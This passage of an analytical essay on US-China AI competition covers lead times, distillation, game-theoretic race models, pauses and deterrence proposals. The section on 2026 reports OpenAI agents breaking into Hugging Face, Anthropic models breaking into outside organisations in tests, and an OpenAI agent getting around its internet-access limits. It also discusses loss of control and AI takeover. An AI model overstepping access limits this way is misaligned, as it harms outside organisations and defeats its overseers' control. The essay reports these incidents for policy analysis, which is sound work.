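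Superintelligence is a more speculative prize. Some people think the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Rendall and his co-authors take this possibility seriously because AI that improves AI could quickly put one state far ahead. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

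Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended, for most purposes, when American astronauts landed on the Moon, but a state that gets ahead in AI has to stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson think it could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, steps that politicians who promise to win the race rarely mention.

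Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, argues that people can be racing even if the situation doesn't reward speed. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she describes several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If the winner of an AI race might be the AI, as she argued in TIME in 2023, then the fact that everyone is hurrying is not evidence that hurrying is wise.

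Both sides tend to overstate how much depends on the choice of label. Dodge and Hochberg agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states are competing for inputs such as chips, factories, talent and electricity. They still want the United States to go as fast as possible and to stay ahead in AI weapons.

### What "fewer but more powerful" would mean

People who say nuclear weapons became fewer and more powerful are counting warheads. In AI there are at least three things to count: the companies that develop frontier models, the models themselves, and the copies of each model running at a given time. One of these numbers can rise while another falls.

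A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow:

copies = chips available / chips needed per copy

Suppose ten companies each have one leading model. Together they own a million chips for running them, and each copy needs ten chips.

| Situation | Developers | Leading models | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Two companies buy out the other eight | 2 | 2 | 100,000 |
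| The two also double the number of chips | 2 | 2 | 200,000 |
| They then halve the chips each copy needs | 2 | 2 | 400,000 |
| All ten survive but switch off 90% of the original chips | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |

In the second row, the industry has become more concentrated, but the amount of AI in use hasn't fallen. If the two remaining models are also better than the ten they replaced, there is more capability than before. Only the last row resembles the nuclear reductions, and in that row no company has closed and no model has disappeared.

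The number of copies could fall while the models improve if a stronger model needed, say, 100 chips per copy, so that a million chips would run only 10,000 copies. But the fall would probably be temporary, because companies make more money if their models are cheaper to run, and they can also buy more chips.

Scrapping also works differently, because a country that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, while a company that shuts down a running copy of a model can start another from the same file of weights whenever it likes.

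Concentration could still make AI safer. Rendall and his colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing something disastrous. The chance that at least one does so is about 40% with ten developers and about 10% with two. Two companies would also be easier to inspect than ten. But those two companies, or the governments that control them, would hold a great deal of power. The calculation also assumes that the two remaining developers are no more reckless than before, which may be wrong if each now thinks it is close to total victory.

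### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

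This makes leads sound more fragile than they are, because the company that releases a new leading model often made the previous one too. The table shows the recent leaders, inferred from Epoch AI's scores for models released up to mid-June 2026.

| Model | Company | Released | Score | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3 weeks |
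| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | at least 7 weeks |

No single model stayed in first place for long, but OpenAI's models held it for at least six months. Their lead was sometimes too small to be meaningful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and the margin of error on each of the top scores spans more than ten points. Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which a public index would not include.

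Leads between countries last longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored about as well in May 2026 as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

The gap that matters most for concentration is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models since January. The gap looks wider when measured in points, averaging 8, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs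 of IKEA furniture assembly.

Even if the lag is really seven or eight months, a handful of companies can't keep a given level of ability to themselves for long. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. By comparison, the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and very few states have built one since.

### How followers catch up

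Leading AI companies sometimes help followers deliberately. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies that release open weights also let rivals build on their models. Arbel and Tokson note that the Chinese company DeepSeek based some of its models on Meta's Llama, and that Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

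A second route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, because the answers contain much of what the leader paid to teach it. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this to Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on China, so it has an interest in publicising these campaigns.

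Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Spies can steal files, and Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out skilled state hackers. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without repeating the training, but would still need chips.

A company also helps its competitors just by showing that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked and shifted their efforts to it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

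Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. That is probably true, but the leader can still gain. A rival that only copies will always be behind, and Chinese models have never closed the gap on Epoch AI's index. Some technologies also spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because success depends on factories, huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. A lead in AI that depends on chips could therefore last longer than one that depends on a training method.

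Leads might also become more valuable without becoming longer. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could plausibly produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary progress.

Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity would limit how fast AI could improve itself. They expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But that doesn't follow, because if both sides improve at the same accelerating rate, the follower stays seven months behind and the gap in ability widens. The follower catches up only if the leader slows down, so the argument depends almost entirely on how soon those limits slow the leader.

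### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American politicians often take for granted that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argues that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

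The story of an AI race has been useful to American companies. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was just a sales pitch. The article's writer and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a study of how companies have promoted the idea of a race, so they are not independent sources.

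Their evidence about China is fairly good. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. The state hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt to build AGI would require and which would be hard to hide. Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

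Some signs suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but the plan appeared after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority. Rendall and colleagues, who also doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

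China is probably not running a crash programme, and Americans have overestimated a rival before, as with the missile gap. It is harder to tell whether China doesn't want to race or lacks the means to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is what holds them back, their priorities might change once they had more of both.

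China's intentions may also matter less than they seem to. A country that reliably follows seven months behind the leader can get close to superintelligence without aiming for it. If American companies build it and the usual ways of copying still work, Chinese companies could have something similar before long. Chinese progress would then depend partly on how fast American companies move.

### Selling chips to a rival

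American chip policy is a good test of whether US officials believe what they say about an AI race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Several of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, which made it sensible to deny China chips, the main input.

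The Trump administration talks even more about winning but has loosened export controls. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI technology worldwide, two days before it was due to take effect. In December it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, with a 25% fee, as Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* reports. Rendall and colleagues take these decisions as a sign that the government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture.

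That seems right if the race is to build superintelligence. A government that thought whoever built it first would dominate the world wouldn't sell its main rival the means to build it for a 25% fee, just as the United States didn't offer plutonium to the Soviet Union in 1950.

But to David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If Chinese companies depend on American chips, Nvidia earns the money and China has less reason to develop its own chips. This is a strategy for market share, and it makes sense only if AGI isn't about to arrive. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction".

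Dodge and Hochberg think this approach gives away America's best advantage. They cite estimates that America's hold over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want strict controls on everything from chips to cloud computing. Existing controls have serious gaps. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services, which let them use a chip in another country without importing it. Lewis doubts that anyone could keep AI from China, because developers can combine larger numbers of weaker chips or write more efficient software.

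The seven-month gap can't settle this disagreement. China has stayed fairly close despite the controls, which fits Lewis's view, but it might have been even closer without them.

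## The argument that a state must match its rival in AI

The matching argument has returned in the debate over superintelligence, usually as advice to the United States about China. It has four premises:

1. China will try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The winner will be able to control what it has built.
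4. China would not return American restraint.

The nuclear version didn't need the premise about control, because a bomb has no goals of its own. It also didn't require a state to be first, since the Soviet Union got the bomb second and still became able to deter an attack. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, coming second is a disaster, and two rivals can't both come first. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, says, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose."

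### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that a dictatorship with such an advantage could make its rule permanent.

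Later in 2024 the US-China commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These slogans support the argument less than they seem to, because an administration that sells advanced chips to China may mean only that American companies should win customers.

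Aschenbrenner also argued that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He thought the most dangerous period would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it during that period to slow down and work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The United States could then use its stronger position to set up an international safety regime.

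If American companies are seven months ahead of China, roughly the average gap on Epoch AI's index, they could stop for four months to work on safety and still be three months ahead. If they were level with China, any stop would put them behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out another good argument for it. Safety researchers may need advanced models to assist them and to study, since results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, and a pause might achieve little. AGI could also cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so people who might benefit have a reason to want it sooner.

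### An invented example

Whether racing makes sense depends partly on how much risk it adds. In an example with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race. The winner gets 100, the loser gets −100, and both get −1,000 if there is a catastrophe. If neither races, each gets 0. The chance of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and two states that both race have an even chance of winning.

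The average results for one of the states are:

- if it races alone, 100(1 − q) − 1,000q;
- if only its rival races, −100(1 − q) − 1,000q;
- if both race, −1,000p, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out.

If q is 2%, for example, racing alone gives 98 − 20 = 78, and being left behind gives −98 − 20 = −118. If p is 10%, a race between the two gives −100. The table adds two more dangerous cases.

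| q | p | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0 | 78 | −118 | −100 |
| 10% | 15% | 0 | −10 | −190 | −150 |
| 10% | 25% | 0 | −10 | −190 | −250 |

With risks of 2% and 10%, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (78 rather than 0) or races (−100 rather than −118). So both race and each gets −100, although each would have got 0 if neither had raced.

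With risks of 10% and 15%, racing against a rival that holds back loses 10, so neither state wants to be the first to race. But each would rather race than be left behind, which makes this a Stag Hunt. A state should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. At exactly 80%, holding back gives 0.2 × −190 = −38, and racing gives 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −150, which is also −38.

With risks of 10% and 25%, the matching argument fails, because even a state whose rival is certain to race does better by losing the race (−190) than by joining it (−250).

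Racing alone is worthwhile only if q is below about 9%. Matching a racer is worthwhile if p is less than 10% plus nine-tenths of q, which is 19% when q is 10%. The reason not to match is therefore the extra danger from a second racer. If a second racer adds no danger, so that p equals q, the state should match its rival however terrible the catastrophe would be, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" where the players behave this way, racing as if the shared risk didn't exist.

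The answer also depends on how bad losing would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red". In the example, an official who thought losing was as bad as the catastrophe would match a racing rival at any risk short of certainty. But even that official wouldn't start a race against a rival that was reliably holding back if q were 10%, since racing alone would still lose 10.

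### Why a leader cuts corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). The model, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), has several teams with different capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's enmity, where total enemies have an enmity of 1.

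Suppose two total enemies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. That gives the follower almost a 30% chance of a safe win, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety first. It is secure only once it reaches 0.2, because the follower would have to cut its safety to zero to catch up and would gain nothing by winning. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

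The general rule for this case is

leader's safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is only 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

This gives Aschenbrenner some support, because doubling the lead lets the leader double its safety level. But racing increases the lead only if the rival doesn't speed up as well, and American progress often speeds up Chinese progress. Halving the enmity would also double the safety level, and a declared race seems more likely to raise enmity than to lower it.

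Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that, in the 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress also makes disaster more likely. A leader that learns it is far ahead can relax, as the Americans could have done when satellites disproved the missile gap. But a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, so better intelligence might make some races more reckless.

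### Safety research and profits

Stafford and colleagues found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, and the invented example shows how. Suppose researchers halve the risks in the Stag Hunt, from 10% and 15% to 5% and 7.5%. A state that races alone now gains 45 instead of losing 10, and if its rival races, racing is still better than being left behind, so the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they had already trusted each other enough to hold back, safety research has raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 7.5%, but if they would have raced anyway, it has halved the chance. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire where mutual restraint was already working, and few people would say that it is working in AI.

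Profits can have the same effect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for returns that states earn on the way to AGI, as well as their beliefs about its costs and timing. In the Stag Hunt, earning 20 along the way would turn the loss of 10 from racing alone into a gain of 10, so each state would race whatever the other did. Nuclear weapons earned their owners nothing while they were being built, but AI companies already earn billions, which makes restraint harder.

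### When a pause could hold

Roussel and colleagues look for conditions in which pausing would serve a state's own interests. They assume that a state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins by racing, and no chance if it wins after pausing. They express the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a harm of 5 means that the catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

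The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing and lower if the loser gets some of the benefits. The higher the uncertainty, the less speed and capability affect who wins.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both can agree to pause if catastrophe costs at least | A state should pause even if its rival races if catastrophe costs at least |
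|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause only if the other does. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about who will win lowers both thresholds. If Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon catch up, the prize for coming first is smaller than racers think, and a joint pause is easier to reach.

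The threshold for pausing alone is surprisingly low, since most people would think human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But this result depends on the odd assumption, in the first row, that a state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of beating a rival that races. Its pause reduces the danger only because of that chance. If a pausing state could never win, the racer would always win and bring the same 15% risk. The state would then always do better by racing, however bad the catastrophe, which brings back the suicide region.

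Roussel and colleagues also find that a laggard can be harder to restrain than a leader. A leader that fears catastrophe may be willing to pause because it can expect to win anyway, but a laggard may see the pause as its only chance to get ahead. If this is right, the United States would need some way to be reassured about China in order to restrain itself, even if Chinese leaders currently have no plans to race.

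They argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Their evidence about governments is weaker, since much of it comes from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Voters' fears change a government's incentives only if its leaders share them or face consequences for ignoring them.

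States and companies can also change their minds during a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms are level and slightly ahead of safety knowledge, both pause to let it catch up. If they are far ahead of it, they race, partly because each further step adds less risk than the one before, so stopping does less good. A firm that plans to race now and pause when AI becomes dangerous may therefore no longer want to pause when that time comes.

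In the model, faster progress on safety favours pausing but may not end the race. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can, the firms may still race because they expect each other to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that Fudenberg and Koh, using a model of this kind, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

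*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. In all of these models, whether states race depends on the prize, the added danger and what each side expects of the other, and nobody has measured any of these well.

### Would winning be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman reject the argument but accept its premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these premises are true, a race would be disastrous even for the country that expected to win.

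A rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has a strong motive to steal the leader's work or attack the project. Theft would end the leader's lead, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack. A race could avoid this danger if the rival hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the leader would have little need to race. The danger could also be avoided if the rival thought it was likely to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

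They also think a country would be more likely to lose control of an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Such an advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. Rapid improvement would also leave researchers less time to find out whether their methods for controlling one system still worked on the next. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers could presumably also defeat the army of the country that built it.

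Even an AI that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win to protect democracy, but a president or company head with a decisive advantage over China would also have one over other Americans. A defender of racing can answer that a possible tyranny at home is better than a probable one from abroad, but the danger at home still makes winning less attractive. If winning were worth 50 in the invented example instead of 100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 5% instead of 9%.

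Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1 to each, and being left behind is worth 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11%, whereas the threshold in the invented Stag Hunt is 80%. Their claim that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" therefore depends on mutual restraint being much better than racing alone.

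Another of their examples is more favourable to racing. In this one, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build the superintelligence and accept the lower risk. If it could reduce the chance of China building one to 5%, it would hold back. This helps explain why both sides of the debate argue so much about China's intentions, because the same government with the same fears would switch from racing to restraint if China became unlikely enough to build one.

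Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs in the racers' view. On that view, a state gets 4 from racing alone, 3 from mutual restraint, 2 from a race and 0 from being left behind, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They lower the payoff for a race to 1 because it would be so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because rivals might steal the leader's models or sabotage its work, so that it never gains a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because states that cooperated could also work together on safety. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the new order makes the game a Stag Hunt.

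The last change assumes that cooperation would go well, which racers would dispute. Without that change, racing alone and mutual restraint would both be worth 3, so a state could choose either even if it trusted its rival.

Their reply to the claim that safety research needs advanced models is more persuasive. Suppose a better model normally replaces the leading one every six months. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get three months with each model. They reach advanced models sooner but have less time to learn from each one. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

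Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead over China to work on safety depends on too many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence, and then accept American terms or lose power without intolerable harm. The United States would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They suggest sharing alignment solutions with rivals, since no country wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods could still make racing more tempting, as Stafford and colleagues warned, but it is probably worth the risk if the rival intends to build superintelligence anyway.

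### What the racers can answer

The most serious reply concerns a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do in that case. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and there are ways to discourage the rival from racing. This is reasonable advice before a race has started, but it doesn't help a president whose advisers are confident that the other side has already begun.

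James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks there is already good evidence that restraint would be one-sided. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Pethokoukis noted that about four weeks earlier the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. He argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but the proposed ban was general, not just American. Washington also hadn't made Beijing an offer, and one company's plan doesn't show how Beijing would respond to one.

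Some who favor racing also expect advanced AI to make war less likely. In her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could strengthen stability between states. AI might, for example, help leaders avoid misjudging each other in a crisis. But governments would first have to get through a period when nobody knew how far to trust the new systems, and a race would give them less time to learn.

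A state can also prepare for a rival's AI without trying to build a better one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however the technology develops. They propose making American AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and finding ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This resembles sufficiency in nuclear strategy. It makes sense if a rival's lead would be dangerous but survivable, but if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, resilience by definition wouldn't be enough.

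### Who held back in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

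These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the delayed run. That fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader can use some of its lead for safety. But the companies stopped after their own systems had caused trouble and exposed them to embarrassment and possible legal action. Each company would have less reason to stop over a danger that everyone shared equally.

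On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of development across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had suggested the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns.

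Altman's promise is a small example of reciprocal restraint. It required fairly little sacrifice, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind. Slowing down together would require much more, and companies can agree that the industry needs to slow down without committing to a particular pace.

OpenAI went further later that month, after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. Google had presumably planned the launch long before, so it probably wasn't exploiting OpenAI's pause, but it didn't hold back the launch to match it.

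Trump rejected a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues cite a mid-September report that he thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. CBS News later quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and its measures check how companies behave but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

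These pauses all came from American companies, so they are poor evidence about whether China would reciprocate American restraint. The US government hasn't tested that by offering to slow down. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help each government find out how worried the other is.

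## Whether mutual threats could steady AI competition

A state that fears falling behind in AI can try to catch up, but it can also threaten its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union coexisted for decades without trusting each other, partly because each could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Some strategists hope that a different kind of threat could restrain competition over superintelligence.

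### What made nuclear deterrence work

Deterrence succeeds when a government thinks that attacking would leave it worse off than doing nothing. Nuclear weapons deter unusually well. Wildeford and Delaney give seven reasons for this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and doubt that most of them apply to AI. The table covers five conditions, most of them from their list.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
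|---|---|---|
| Forces survive an attack | Holds: submarines are very hard to find | Fails for large data centres, holds for hidden copies of a model |
| Nobody doubts the damage | Holds: one warhead can wreck a city | Unknown |
| The victim can identify the attacker | Usually holds | Holds for missile strikes, often fails for cyberattacks |
| Thresholds are visible | Mostly holds | Fails: ability grows by degrees |
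| Weapons do nothing until ordered | Holds, apart from accidents | Fails for AI agents |

A state can hide a copy of a model's weights in an ordinary safe, which is far easier than hiding a submarine. But running the copy takes a great many chips, and satellites can detect the largest data centres.

We can only guess how much damage a hostile AI could do to a prepared enemy. The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 failed against most of its targets. Defenders can also repair a software flaw after an attacker has used it, which they cannot do for a city destroyed by a nuclear weapon.

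Wildeford and Delaney think advanced AI could disguise who launched a cyberattack by imitating another country's coding style. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. Attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage.

Although nuclear thresholds were also imperfect, as Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket showed in 1995, a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. No comparable event would show a government that its rival's model had become dangerous.

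A warhead has no goals, but AI agents can act without their developer's permission, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A government that relied on such systems to deter its enemy would also have to worry about restraining them.

Both sides also need to understand the situation in roughly the same way. Most influential advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is close, so an American threat to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence might puzzle them more than frighten them.

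### Why second place gives no second strike

China's small nuclear arsenal could threaten American cities because a missile can destroy a city without first defeating the army that defends it. If a Chinese company has the second-best AI model, seven months behind an American one, that model can write software, win customers and help spies, but its existence doesn't expose Americans to an unbearable loss.

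A trailing state might threaten to use its model for something terrible, such as a cyberattack on power grids. But the leader's better model might block the attack, and neither side could be sure beforehand whether it would, so the threat would be a poor deterrent.

The trailing state still has its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks they are enough to prevent domination. He says conflicts between great powers used to be like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, but nuclear weapons made them more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

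North Korea is the best example. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic power, but they have had little success coercing it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race can still protect its independence. The matching argument's premise that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else would then be false.

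### The proposal to threaten the project itself

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doesn't think states can rely on their nuclear weapons. In 2025 he, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four steps:

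1. One state gets close to superintelligence. Its rivals fear that it will dominate them, or that it will lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. The project reaches an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing better AI. Research in which AI merely assists people doesn't count.
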